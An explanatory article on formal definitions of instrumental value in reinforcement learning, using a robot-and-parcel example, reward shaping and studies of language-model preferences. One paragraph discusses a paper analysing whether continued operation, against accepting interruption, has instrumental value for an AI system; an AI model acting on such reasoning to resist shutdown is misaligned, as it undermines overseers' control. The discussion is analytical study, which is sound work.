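# Formal definitions of instrumental value for actions in reinforcement learning

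## What does it mean to call an action instrumentally valuable?

An action has instrumental value when it is good for what it leads to. Fetching a key is valuable because it lets you open a door, and opening the door is valuable because of what is behind it. Philosophers have long described this idea in words. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from numerical rewards, makes it mathematically exact. Once we describe a decision in terms of states, actions, probabilities and rewards, we can calculate what an action leads to and how good that is. But there is more than one way to do this calculation, and the same action can look valuable under one method and worthless under another.

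### Ends and means

The opposite of instrumental value is terminal value, the value a thing has for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) illustrates the difference with Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she chooses them because she enjoys them more, eating them is an end in itself. If she chooses them because she believes they are good for her health, eating them is a means, and she may dislike them. Her choice is the same in both cases, but the best way to help her is different. An Alice who enjoys vegetables would like them more often, while one who only wants to be healthy would be better off with a healthier kind of ice cream. If vegetables turned out to do nothing for health, Alice would lose the second reason for eating them but not the first.

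Philosophers usually write "intrinsic" where computer scientists write "terminal". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* describes intrinsic value as the value a thing has "in itself" or "for its own sake". A thing can have both intrinsic and instrumental value. For example, Alice may eat vegetables both because she likes them and because she wants to be healthy.

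Psychologists who study conditioning call behaviour "instrumental" when an animal has learned it through its consequences. *Exploring the cognitive and motor functions of the basal ganglia* describes instrumental (or "operant") conditioning as the process by which animals learn to behave so as to gain reward and avoid punishment. Pavlovian behaviour, by contrast, arises from the link between a stimulus and an event such as the arrival of food, whether or not the response benefits the animal. *Motivational Mechanisms and Outcome Expectancies Underlying the Approach Bias toward Addictive Substances* recounts an experiment by Hershberger in which the two conflict. A food bowl moved away from hungry chicks at twice the speed at which they ran toward it, and moved closer at twice the speed at which they ran away, so to eat they had to learn to run away from the food. An action's instrumental value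 depends on what the action is good for, not on how it was learned. A robot that works out from a floor plan that a key will open a door can take an instrumentally valuable action without ever having handled a key.

### States, policies and returns

*Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Murphy (2025), sets out the field's standard model, the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent is in some state s and takes an action a. It receives a reward r, and the process moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so anything in the past that still matters, such as whether a robot already holds a key, has to be part of the state. A policy, written π, gives the agent's action, or a probability for each action, in every state. An episode is one run of the process up to an end state, after which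 the agent receives no more reward.

Rewards arrive at different times, and adding them up takes a convention about delay. The return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the present action, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. The discount γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. In Murphy's example, with a discount of 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 15 steps off counts as 0.86, and at 17 steps it counts as 0.84. One can think of this as impatience. Murphy also reads it as risk: a discount of 0.9 amounts to assuming a one-in-ten chance, at every step, that the interaction stops there.

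Since both the process and the policy may involve chance, the return is a random quantity, and the definitions use its expectation:

Vπ(s) = the expected return from state s if the agent follows π

Qπ(s, a) = the expected return from state s if the agent takes action a now and follows π afterwards

V is the state value and Q is the action value. In the definition of Q, the policy π chooses every action after the one being evaluated, so it is called the *continuation*. An optimal policy has a state value at least as high as any other policy's in every state, and its values are written V* and Q*. So Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then acting optimally.

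The action value splits into two parts, by a relation known as Bellman's equation:

Qπ(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vπ(s′)

The left-hand term, R(s, a), is the expected immediate reward. The right-hand term sums over all possible next states and accounts for what the action leads to.

The weight of the right-hand term depends on the discount. Murphy illustrates this with a line of five cells in which the episode stops at either end and entering the bottom cell gives a reward of 1. With a discount of 0, only the last step down has any value, even though the earlier steps down also lead towards the goal. With a discount of 0.9, the three possible steps down are worth 1, 0.9 and 0.81, falling with distance from the goal. With a discount of 1, delay doesn't reduce value, so all three are worth 1. A step *up* from the middle cell is also worth 1, because the agent can turn round later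 and still get the full reward.

### The parcel example

A robot stands at a closed door with a parcel on the other side. Reaching the parcel gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The robot has three possible actions.

- "Force" opens the door at once with probability 0.6, and the robot gets the parcel in that same step. Otherwise the episode ends with nothing.
- "Fetch key" takes one step and pays nothing. The robot is then at the door with the key, and "unlock" gets it to the parcel with probability 0.9. If the lock jams, the episode ends with nothing.
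- "Recharge" pays 0.7 at once and ends the episode.

The discount is 0.9. Assume that the robot, once it has the key, always goes on to unlock the door. Then the three action values are

Q(force) = 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

Q(fetch key) = 0 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 1) = 0.81

Q(recharge) = 0.7

In the middle line, the 0.9 inside the brackets is the chance that the lock opens, and the 0.9 outside is the discount for the step spent fetching the key.

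| Action | Expected reward in the first step | Probability of getting the parcel | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fetch key, then unlock | 0 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Recharge | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

Fetching the key has the highest return, so the optimal value of the start state, V*, is 0.81. It is also the only one of the three that earns no reward by itself, so all of its value comes from the unlocking it makes possible.

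### What a definition has to fix

The claim "fetching the key is instrumentally valuable" is incomplete until we specify the goal, what the robot will do next, and what the alternative to fetching the key would have been.

An action's instrumental value depends on the goal. If the goal is the parcel, fetching the key serves it well and recharging does not serve it at all. If the goal is a full battery, the reverse is true. If the goal is the highest return, both actions have some value, 0.81 for fetching the key and 0.7 for recharging. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes "credit" as the influence of an action on achieving a goal, and notes that one must describe goals formally before defining credit formally. To do this, it adopts the reward hypothesis, which holds that one can express every goal or purpose as the maximisation of an expected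 sum of rewards. Murphy remarks that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". A narrower way to describe goals is the goal-conditioned MDP, which gives a reward of 1 if the agent reaches a named goal state and 0 otherwise. The parcel would be such a goal if recharging gave no reward.

The continuation matters just as much and is easier to forget. Suppose that once the robot has the key, it unlocks the door only half the time and otherwise gives up, which ends the episode with nothing. The lock and key are unchanged, but the goal probability of fetching the key, the chance that the robot gets the parcel if it takes this action and the stated continuation follows, drops from 0.9 to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The expected return drops from 0.81 to 0.405, which makes fetching the key the worst of the three actions instead of the best. Forcing the door and recharging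 keep their values because the robot has no decisions left after either one. In general, if the robot unlocks the door with probability q, fetching the key has an expected return of 0.81q. This exceeds the return from forcing the door when q is above about 0.74, and the return from recharging when q is above about 0.86.

The choice of continuation depends on what we want to know. We can use the optimal continuation to calculate what the key makes possible, as a locksmith selling keys would, or the robot's actual policy to calculate what is likely to come of it, as an engineer debugging the robot would.

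Even the sign of an action's instrumental value also depends on the baseline, the alternative against which the action is measured. Forcing the door adds 0.6 to the expected return compared with ending the episode empty-handed, but it yields 0.1 less than recharging and 0.21 less than fetching the key. If only the parcel matters and one counts probabilities instead of returns, forcing the door gains 0.6 over recharging and loses 0.3 against fetching the key. The standard choice in reinforcement learning is the advantage function, Q − V, which measures an action against the policy's own expected return in that state.

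*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) specifies all of this when it considers whether continuing to run has instrumental value for a system. It compares a policy that maintains operation with one that accepts interruption, under the same environment model, criterion and history. On its account, the criterion favours continued operation when the first policy has the higher value. The criterion supplies the goal, the policy that accepts interruption supplies the baseline, and each policy specifies the continuation because it covers all later behaviour. These details make it clear how continued operation could lack instrumental value, for example because the task may already be complete or another system may take over.

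### The competing definitions

Several definitions are in use, and each takes a different quantity as the measure of instrumental value.

- On the expected-return definition, an action's instrumental value is its action value, Qπ(s, a).
- On the goal-probability definition, it is the chance that the agent reaches a named goal if it takes the action and a stated continuation follows.
- On the comparative definition, it is the amount by which the action improves the return or the goal probability over a baseline.
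- On the causal definition, an action is instrumental when the agent chooses it for the sake of one of its effects, much as Arbital's *Instrumental* describes opening the car door in order to drive to the store in order to have milk.
- On the many-goals definition, which *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) states for actions, an action is "convergently instrumental" when it helps to achieve a range of objectives, and instrumental convergence is the claim that some means are useful in this way for a wide range of final goals.

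Other writers define instrumental value for states instead of actions. Marklund and colleagues express terminal goals through the reward function and instrumental goals through the optimal value function, so a state can have a low reward but a high value because of the rewards that can be reached from it. They use the term *conflation* for cases where a reward function mixes some of that value with the true reward. *Utility Engineering* (2025) uses the same idea to test large language models on 20 small processes, each with two starting states and two final states. It counts a model's preferences as instrumental in structure if rewards on the final states alone can account, through the transition probabilities, for the utilities the model assigns to all four states.

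*A logical analysis of instrumentality judgments* (2022) defines instrumentality without using rewards. Whether a type of action is an instrument for an outcome depends on what the agent expects of it at that moment, while its quality as an instrument depends on its past record. An excellent instrument has always led to the outcome in the agent's past, a better one has succeeded more than the other available instruments, and a good one has met some threshold of success.

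## Is an action's instrumental value simply its expected return?

The simplest proposal is to define an action's instrumental value as its action value Q(s, a), which is its expected return under a given continuation. In the parcel example, fetching the key then has an instrumental value of 0.81, recharging 0.7 and forcing the door 0.6. Somebody who only wants to know what the robot should do can compare these values under the same continuation and needs no other number.

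The proposal is too broad, though, as an account of the word "instrumental". Recharging gets 0.7 although it leads to nothing further, since the episode ends once the robot collects its reward. If an action's instrumental value comes from what it leads to, recharging should have none.

### What an action pays and what it leads to

Bellman's equation splits an action's value into the expected reward for the action itself (the *immediate term*) and the expected discounted value of the next state (the *future term*). One way to repair the proposal is to count only the future term as instrumental value.

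Fetching the key has a value of 0 + 0.81, so it is wholly instrumental. Recharging has a value of 0.7 + 0, so it is not instrumental at all. Both results seem right. But forcing the door has a value of 0.6 + 0, so it also counts as not instrumental, which is odd because people rarely force a door for its own sake.

The refinement also removes the guarantee of a higher return. If recharging gave a reward of 0.9 instead of 0.7, fetching the key would still have the higher future term, 0.81 against 0, but recharging would have the higher return. An action with a higher future term has a higher return only if it gains more in that term than it gives up in immediate reward.

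The odd result for forcing the door comes from a detail of bookkeeping. The robot gets its reward for *arriving* at the parcel, in the same step in which it forces the door, so the whole reward falls into the immediate term. Suppose instead that the reward belongs to *being* in the room with the parcel, and the robot collects it one step later. To make up for the extra step of discounting, let the reward be 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Forcing the door now pays nothing at once and has a future term of 0.9 × 0.6 × 1.11 = 0.6. The robot has the same options, the same chances and the same action values as before, yet forcing the door has gone from not instrumental at all to wholly instrumental. (If we left the reward at 1, forcing the door would be worth 0.54 and fetching the key 0.73, simply because the robot waits longer for the parcel.)

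Researchers use both conventions. Marklund and colleagues, for instance, define rewards on states alone. If the reward depends only on the agent's current state, every action available there has the same immediate term, so the actions' values differ only in the future term. Recharging becomes a means to a full battery, and forcing the door becomes a means to the parcel. This is attractive because it fits the idea that we act to bring about states of affairs. It also restores the guarantee, but it does so by making the future term rank actions exactly as Q does, so the refined proposal adds nothing to the simple one when we compare actions.

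If this were the only freedom in the model, we could agree on a convention and move on. There is a much larger one.

### Shifting value between the two terms

A learner that gets a reward only at the end may wait a long time for its first success, so designers often add rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts that early attempts changed the optimal policy in unpredictable ways. In one, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, and the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

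Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a kind of bonus that avoids this. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides of the same title, explains it with a simplified bicycle ride along a row of states. Each step costs 1 and reaching the goal pays 100. If the designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction, a step forward and a step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1, and without a discount the agent does better by going back and forth for ever than by reaching the goal. The remedy is to give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and to add to the reward for each move from s to s′ the amount

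F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains the potential of a state on entering it and loses it on leaving. The agent now loses an extra 3 in reward when it steps back along the row, so it gains nothing by going back and forth. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding F does not change the optimal policies, whatever potential the designer picks.

The proof is short. Optimal action values satisfy

Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

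where E is the expectation over next states and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the expectation:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

The part R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is the shaped reward, so this is Bellman's equation for the shaped problem, and Q* − Φ solves it. Every action in state s loses the same amount, Φ(s), and the best action remains the best. Klassen adds that the same identity holds for any policy, so shaping preserves near-optimal policies as well as optimal ones. (In the parcel example the potential of an ended episode has to be 0, since the robot never leaves that state and so never pays anything back.)

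Shaping keeps the ranking of actions, but it does not keep the split between the two terms. After shaping they are

immediate term = R(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

future term = γE[V(s′) − Φ(s′)]

The amount γE[Φ(s′)] has moved from the future term to the immediate term. Since Φ can be any function of the state, we can move any amount.

In the robot example, suppose the potential is 0.9 for standing at the door with the key and 0 for every other state. Fetching the key now gives an immediate reward of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Its future term is 0, because the expected reward of 0.9 for unlocking the door is cancelled by the 0.9 subtracted when the robot leaves that state. The robot's best policy and all three action values at the closed door are unchanged, but fetching the key has gone from wholly instrumental to wholly terminal. With a potential of 2, fetching the key would have an immediate reward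 of 1.8 and a future term of −0.99, so its terminal value would exceed its total value.

The most radical choice is to set the potential equal to the optimal state value, Φ = V*. The closed door then has a potential of 0.81 and the door with the key 0.9. The immediate rewards become

Fetch key: 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0

Force: 0.6 − 0.81 = −0.21

Recharge: 0.7 − 0.81 = −0.11

Every future term is 0, because the optimal value of every state in the shaped problem is V* − V* = 0. Under the refined proposal, then, no action in this problem has any instrumental value. The robot fetches the key because the other two actions bring an immediate negative reward, and it would act optimally even if it considered only the next reward. The three numbers are the actions' advantages, Q − V, under the optimal policy. Klassen points out that this potential would make learning easy, and that designers can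 look for good potentials by estimating V*. In a grid where each step has a reward of −1 and a move succeeds with probability 0.8, one such estimate is minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8.

Each cell below gives the immediate term followed by the future term.

| Action | Original reward | Φ = 0.9 at the door with the key, 0 elsewhere | Φ = V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.6 + 0 | 0.6 + 0 | −0.21 + 0 |
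| Fetch key | 0 + 0.81 | 0.81 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Recharge | 0.7 + 0 | 0.7 + 0 | −0.11 + 0 |

Someone who repeatedly watches the robot fetch the key and unlock the door cannot tell which of these columns describes its reward. Optimal behaviour therefore does not determine the split between means and ends.

Watching the robot learn may not help either. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives potential-based rewards with one that receives the plain reward but has its initial Q-values set from the potential. Both make the same updates throughout, and under a broad class of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable. Under those policies, a robot given a potential-based reward for holding the key would behave just like one that started with a correspondingly high estimate of the value of holding it.

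The 1999 theorem also has a converse, which says that apart from rescaling the reward, any change that isn't a potential difference can make a worse policy optimal under the new reward, unless we know something more about the MDP. When we do know the MDP, even more rewards fit the same behaviour. In the parcel example, forcing the door could have any expected reward below 0.81, however negative, and the robot would still go for the key. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by characterising all transformations that preserve optimal policies.

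We can test whether the robot values the key for its own sake by breaking the lock. A robot that did would still fetch the key, just as an Alice who enjoys vegetables keeps eating them after learning that they do nothing for her health. The robot with the potential of 0.9 on the key recharges instead. It would get 0.81 for fetching the key and lose 0.9 one step later, which is discounted to 0.81, so the trip is worth 0. It also recharges under the original reward. So the test shows that fetching the key is worthwhile only as a means to opening the door. But this is a fact about how Q changes when the world changes, and we can't infer it from the two terms of a single Q.

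### Taking the reward as a statement of what someone wants

One can reply that we don't need to infer the parcel's value from the robot's behaviour, because the person who set up the problem wrote it down in the reward function. If we take that function as a statement of what the person wants for its own sake, the original reward and its shaped versions are different statements, even though the same policy is best under all of them. Under the original reward, the owner wants the parcel and doesn't care about the key. Under the version with a potential of 0.9 on the key, the owner is pleased when the robot gets the key and equally displeased when it moves on, which is true of hardly any parcel owners. Once we have settled what the owner wants, the immediate term measures how far an action supplies it directly and the future term measures how far the action leads to it, so the split is meaningful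 again.

This reply seems right to me in substance, but it means that evidence for the split must come from somewhere other than the optimal policy.

It could come from asking the owner, for example, or from knowing what people usually want parcels for. Marklund and colleagues use the reward function to express a human's preferences over policies: the human prefers the policy with the higher long-run average reward. A ranking of policies alone could not single out one reward function, because without a discount, the shaping terms for entering and leaving states cancel over a long run, so a shaped reward gives every policy the same average as the original. The further assumption that the reward function records the human's terminal goals singles it out.

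*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) proceeds in the same order. It starts with a utility function, which describes how an agent values outcomes, and derives action values from it using assumptions about how a partner will behave and how the interaction will unfold. An action's value can therefore change while the agent's preferences stay fixed. For example, an owner who wants only the parcel would value fetching the key at 0.81 if the lock opens nine times in ten and at 0.45 if it opens half the time, but would want the parcel equally in both cases.

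Inferring values from behaviour is harder than predicting behaviour from values. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses a language model's choices to infer a value for each state the model could move to next, such that moves to higher-valued states are more probable. It interprets this value as the agent's subjective value of the state. If we applied the method to our robot, holding the key would get a high value, but we still would not know whether the robot treats the key as a means or as an end.

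### Means and ends in the stated preferences of language models

Researchers can also ask a language model directly which outcomes it prefers. *Utility Engineering* bases its instrumentality test on such answers. It describes two states of the world, asks the model which it would prefer, and repeats the question with the options in the opposite order. It then fits a utility to each state, so that the greater the difference between two utilities, the more reliably the model picks the state with the higher utility.

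In one of the 20 processes, the first starting state has a 70% chance of leading to the good ending and the second has a 20% chance. Suppose the model's utilities for the good and bad endings are 1 and 0. If it values the starting states purely as means to the endings, their utilities should be 0.7 and 0.2. The *instrumentality loss* measures how far the model's four utilities are from the best-fitting value function with rewards on only the two endings. A model that assigned 0.2 to the first starting state and 0.7 to the second would have a high loss, because any rewards that favor the good ending also give the first starting state the higher value.

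The loss fell substantially as models grew. As a control, the researchers replaced the realistic transition probabilities with unrealistic ones, for example by making hard work *lower* the chance of a promotion, and the loss was much higher. They conclude that language models value some outcomes as means to an end. The newest models they tested, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2, date from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on 2026 models.

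The control rules out the possibility that the value functions are flexible enough to fit anything. But the argument from shaping applies here too. The fit allows rewards only at the endings. If we also allowed rewards at the starting states, *any* four utilities would fit perfectly, because an immediate reward could make up whatever the endings left unexplained. So a low loss means that we can account for the model's utilities without supposing that it values hard work for its own sake. Simplicity is a reason to leave such a reward out, but the model could still value hard work for its own sake by exactly the amount that makes the utilities fit.

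A model could value hard work because it has worked out that hard work tends to lead to promotion, or because it has picked up a favourable view of hard work from millions of texts by people who had already worked that out. Either would give a low loss with realistic probabilities. The high loss in the control means that the models' utilities did not match the reversed probabilities. An agent that accepted those probabilities and calculated its utilities from them would have matched them.

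In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) cast doubt on the utilities themselves. They note that philosophers often think representations of this kind are easy to construct, because one can fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices without learning how the agent would choose in new cases. They wrote weaker and stronger versions of outcomes from *Utility Engineering* to make 100 ladders of seven rungs, then compared every rung with 30 other outcomes. A model with coherent values should choose a higher rung at least as often as a lower one against the same alternative. On average, only 59.5% of the seven-rung sequences met this standard. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning did best, at 80.1%. Coherence did not rise steadily with model size. With reasoning switched off, the smallest version of GPT-5.4 scored 25.3%, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%.

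Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that this standard is demanding. Each comparison consisted of 20 trials, so a single stray answer could spoil a sequence, and the models' choices followed the rungs closely on average. The study also did not test instrumentality. Still, it weakens the case that a trend found in models up to 2024 will continue, and the instrumentality loss can be no more trustworthy than the utilities used to compute it.

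Even if the utilities are sound, they describe what a model says it prefers, and acting for the sake of an end takes more than stated preferences. *Utility Engineering* includes one test with free-form answers, in which a model might have to name the one painting it would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time. But naming a painting only chooses an outcome, and the test doesn't require any intermediate step towards it, such as fetching a key.

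Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested a case closer to the parcel example. They gave seven models competitive writing tasks, such as essays and grant abstracts, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their text won. Writing well was therefore a means to the outcome. If extra effort raises the chance of winning by 20 percentage points, it is worth a fifth of what the model gains from the outcome. A model that pursued its own preferences should therefore work harder for outcomes it ranks higher.

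The models' fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices between outcomes, but judges who could not see the incentive preferred the text written for the high-ranked outcome only 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The result did not change when the difference in utility was larger or when the models could reason before writing their essays. The models were able to write better, since judges preferred their text 76.8% of the time when Zhou and Ackerman simply urged them to make an effort.

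The models might not have believed the sponsor was real. They wrote *worse* when winning would fund something harmful, so they did not ignore the stated consequences altogether, but training against harmful requests could explain that even if they did not believe in the sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman left out the most advanced models because of the cost, and they allow that preferences might guide behaviour in settings they did not try. They report some evidence of this from Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' donation advice and refusals followed their preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. At least in these writing tasks, a model's utilities for outcomes poorly predicted how it valued the means of bringing them about.

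## When does a better chance of reaching a goal mean a higher return?

We cannot tell from an action's value which part of it is instrumental, but we can choose a goal and ask how likely the action is to bring it about under a stated continuation. The goal-probability definition defines the instrumental value of an action a as this probability, written p(a).

With the parcel as the goal, p is 0.9 for fetching the key, 0.6 for forcing the door and 0 for recharging. This fits the ordinary idea of a means better than the action values did. Recharging gets no credit because it does not help reach the goal, and forcing the door gets credit even though success comes in the same step. Reward shaping can move value freely between the immediate and future terms, but it does not change p for a given continuation because p does not depend on rewards.

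This is also the definition's weakness, because a robot that maximizes only p ignores how long it takes to get the parcel and what it gains and loses on the way, so it may end up with a lower return.

### Past successes and future chances

The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright judged an instrument by how well it serves its purpose. *A logical analysis of instrumentality judgments*, by Van Berkel, Lyon and Pascucci, turns his account into a formal definition. Its main example is someone who wants to open a parcel and could use a knife, use scissors or rip the cardboard. On this definition, a type of action is an instrument for an outcome if it has led to the outcome at least once in the agent's past and the agent expects it to do so in the immediate future. Its grade depends on its past record, and it is excellent only if it has succeeded every time.

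If the doors, the locks and the robot's later behaviour stay the same, the share of attempts that succeed approaches p in the long run, but over a few attempts it can differ greatly from p. If a robot has forced only one door and succeeded, forcing has a perfect record and counts as an "excellent" instrument, even though its goal probability is 0.6. Unlocking succeeds nine times in ten, but the chance of ten successes in a row is only about 35%, and a single failure ends the perfect record. Under the same definition, a beginner's throw counts as excellent if the first dart hits the bullseye. Van Berkel, Lyon and Pascucci therefore suggest requiring a minimum number of attempts. They also suggest counting only recent ones, say the last 100 throws, so that a player's early practice does not obscure present skill.

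This definition does not cover sequences of actions. Unlocking the door can be an instrument for getting the parcel, but fetching the key can only be an instrument for having the key, because the parcel comes a step later. Goal probability covers both cases because the continuation includes the later steps.

The logical definition also depends on what the agent believes. If somebody changed the lock last night, the robot may still expect the key to work, so fetching it and unlocking the door would still look like a good plan, even though the plan's probability of reaching the goal is now 0. A robot with an accurate floor plan can calculate p for a door it has never seen, but the logical definition requires at least one past success. Van Berkel, Lyon and Pascucci leave advice and theoretical knowledge for future work. The relevant quantity for predicting an action's return is p, and the agent's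 record is evidence about p.

### When the two are equal

Suppose that the robot gets a reward of 1 when it first reaches the parcel, that nothing else brings any reward, and that the discount is 1. The return is then 1 if the robot gets the parcel and 0 if it doesn't, so

Q(a) = p(a) × 1 + (1 − p(a)) × 0 = p(a)

In this case a better chance of reaching the goal simply is a higher expected return.

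We reward only the first arrival at the goal, or end the episode there, because if every step in the goal state earned a reward, the return would also depend on how long the agent stayed. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) gives a reward of 1 per step in the goal state, and notes that an agent maximising value would then stay at the end of a maze if the game didn't stop. With that reward, if the robot could stay with the parcel for two steps after forcing the door but only one after unlocking it, forcing would be worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and fetching the key 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

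With a discount of 1 and no other rewards, a sure route of three steps and a sure route of 300 steps are equally good. *Finding minimal action sequences with a simple evaluation of actions* (2014) describes this as the difference between asking "was the outcome achieved?" and asking "how well was the outcome achieved?", and studies how a learner behaves when its feedback answers only the first question. The simulated learner moved in eight directions on a 12 by 12 grid and had 115 steps to reach the goal, so a huge number of routes would succeed. After a success, the learning rule strengthened every action along the route, but strengthened earlier actions more slowly. The learners found the shortest route anyway and kept to it for a long while. With much more training, they began to add unnecessary actions.

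So an agent can seem to value speed even when its measure of success doesn't depend on speed. The short routes resulted from how the learner updated its behavior, and they did not last.

### The general relation

Now let the goal have any reward R, let the discount be below 1, and allow other rewards. Let T be the number of steps of delay before the goal's reward arrives, with T = 0 if it arrives in the same step as the action. The goal contributes γᵀR to the return if the agent reaches it and nothing otherwise. On average it contributes

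p(a) × E[γᵀ | the agent reaches the goal] × R

Call the middle factor d(a), the expected discount at arrival given success. Let c(a) be the expected discounted sum of all other rewards, including those that come after the goal or after a failure. Then

Q(a) = p(a) · d(a) · R + c(a)

In the parcel example, where R = 1, the parts are as follows.

| Action | p | d | c | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
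| Fetch key | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Recharge | 0 | none | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Recharging has no d because it never leads to the parcel, and its first term is simply 0.

This gives a condition under which a better chance guarantees a higher return. Suppose that R is positive and that action a has a higher goal probability than action b. Then a also has the higher expected return if d(a) is positive and neither d nor c is lower for a than for b. To prove it, subtract one action value from the other:

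Q(a) − Q(b) = R · [p(a)d(a) − p(b)d(b)] + [c(a) − c(b)]

and rewrite the first bracket as

[p(a) − p(b)] · d(a) + p(b) · [d(a) − d(b)]

The left-hand product is positive because a has the better chance, and the right-hand product is at least 0 because a's discount at arrival is no lower. The difference in c is at least 0 as well, so Q(a) is higher than Q(b). (If b never reaches the goal, the condition on d drops out.)

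The result above is derived here from the definition of the return, not quoted from the literature. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) comes close to stating it. The paper gives a reward only for reaching a goal state and describes a policy's value as "directly proportional" to the probability of reaching the goal. In the notation above, c is 0 and Q = pdR, so this is true if d is the same for every policy. But the paper uses a discount below 1, so d is lower for longer routes. Forcing the door and fetching the key have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 but values of 0.6 and 0.81, which are not in proportion. The slip seems harmless for the paper's purposes. To test whether every route to the goal passes through a certain state, it only checks whether a value is above 0, and a positive value stays above 0 when delay reduces it.

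The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Fetching the key has a lower d than forcing the door, so the condition doesn't apply, but fetching the key still has the higher return because its advantage in p outweighs its disadvantage in d. When c is equal, the action with the higher product pd has the higher return.

### A better chance but a later arrival

If the robot fetches the key, it reaches the parcel one step later, so its return is 0.9γ. This is higher than the 0.6 for forcing the door only if γ is above 2/3. With a discount of 0.5, fetching the key has a return of only 0.45, even though it gives the robot the best chance of getting the parcel.

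Moving the key farther away has the same effect. If the discount stays at 0.9 and the key is three steps away instead of one, fetching it is worth 0.9 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.66, which is better than forcing the door but worse than recharging. At four steps it is worth 0.59 and comes last. The probability of reaching the goal by fetching the key is 0.9 at every distance.

Routes with the same average delay can have different values of d, because d is the average of γᵀ, not γ raised to the average of T. Suppose one route always takes five extra steps, and another takes either none or ten with equal probability. With a discount of 0.9, the steady route has d = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 and the erratic one has d = (1 + 0.9¹⁰)/2 ≈ 0.67. If the steady route succeeds with probability 0.9 and the erratic one with probability 0.8, the steady route has a slightly lower return (0.531 compared with 0.539), even though it is more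 likely to succeed and has the same average delay.

Whether delay makes return differ from the probability of reaching the goal depends on what the discount represents. Murphy reads a discount of 0.9 as a one-in-ten risk, at every step, that the interaction stops. The 0.81 for fetching the key is then a goal probability, the chance that nothing interrupts the robot during the extra step multiplied by the chance that the lock opens. If p includes the risk of interruption, nothing is left to discount, so d is 1 for every action and Tulli and colleagues' proportionality holds exactly. If the discount represents impatience, return and probability do differ, because the owner would accept a smaller chance of the parcel to have it sooner.

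### A better chance but less of everything else

Forcing the door has a better chance of getting the parcel than recharging does, 0.6 against 0, but a lower return, 0.6 against 0.7, because c is 0.7 for recharging and 0 for forcing. If the parcel is worth R, forcing the door returns 0.6R, which is more than recharging returns once R exceeds about 1.17. Fetching the key returns 0.81R, which is more than recharging returns once R exceeds about 0.86.

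Penalties count as negative amounts in c, so if the robot's trip to fetch the key carried an effort penalty of more than 0.21, the trip would be worth less than forcing the door.

It's easy to forget that c also includes whatever happens after a failure. Suppose that a robot that fails to force the door can still go and recharge in the next step, while a robot whose key jams in the lock is stuck. Forcing the door now has

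c = 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.252

and a return of 0.852, which beats the 0.81 for fetching the key. The robot should start with the action that is more likely to fail, because failing costs it less.

Goal probability doesn't measure how an action fails. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) make a similar point in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, using a textbook grid with a goal cell and a fire. If the task is only to reach the goal as quickly as possible, it doesn't distinguish an agent that walks straight into the fire from one that stays at the start for ever. Both have a goal probability of 0, though few people would be indifferent between them.

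Often c includes things that nobody thought to mention. Tulli and colleagues imagine a tourist who asks for a way to the art museum and assumes the route will run above ground, across the river and through the city centre. An assistant that knows about the metro may find a route with just as good a chance of reaching the museum, but the tourist would miss the sights along the way, which they also wanted to see but didn't include in the stated goal.

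R must also be positive. If the "goal" is a jammed lock, and fetching the key leads to it with probability 0.1 while another action leads to it with probability 0.3, the higher probability doesn't make the other action better.

### What a goal must be like to have a return

So far we have assumed that there is a return to compare with the probability of reaching the goal. The reward hypothesis, if true, would guarantee this for every goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly which goals the hypothesis holds for.

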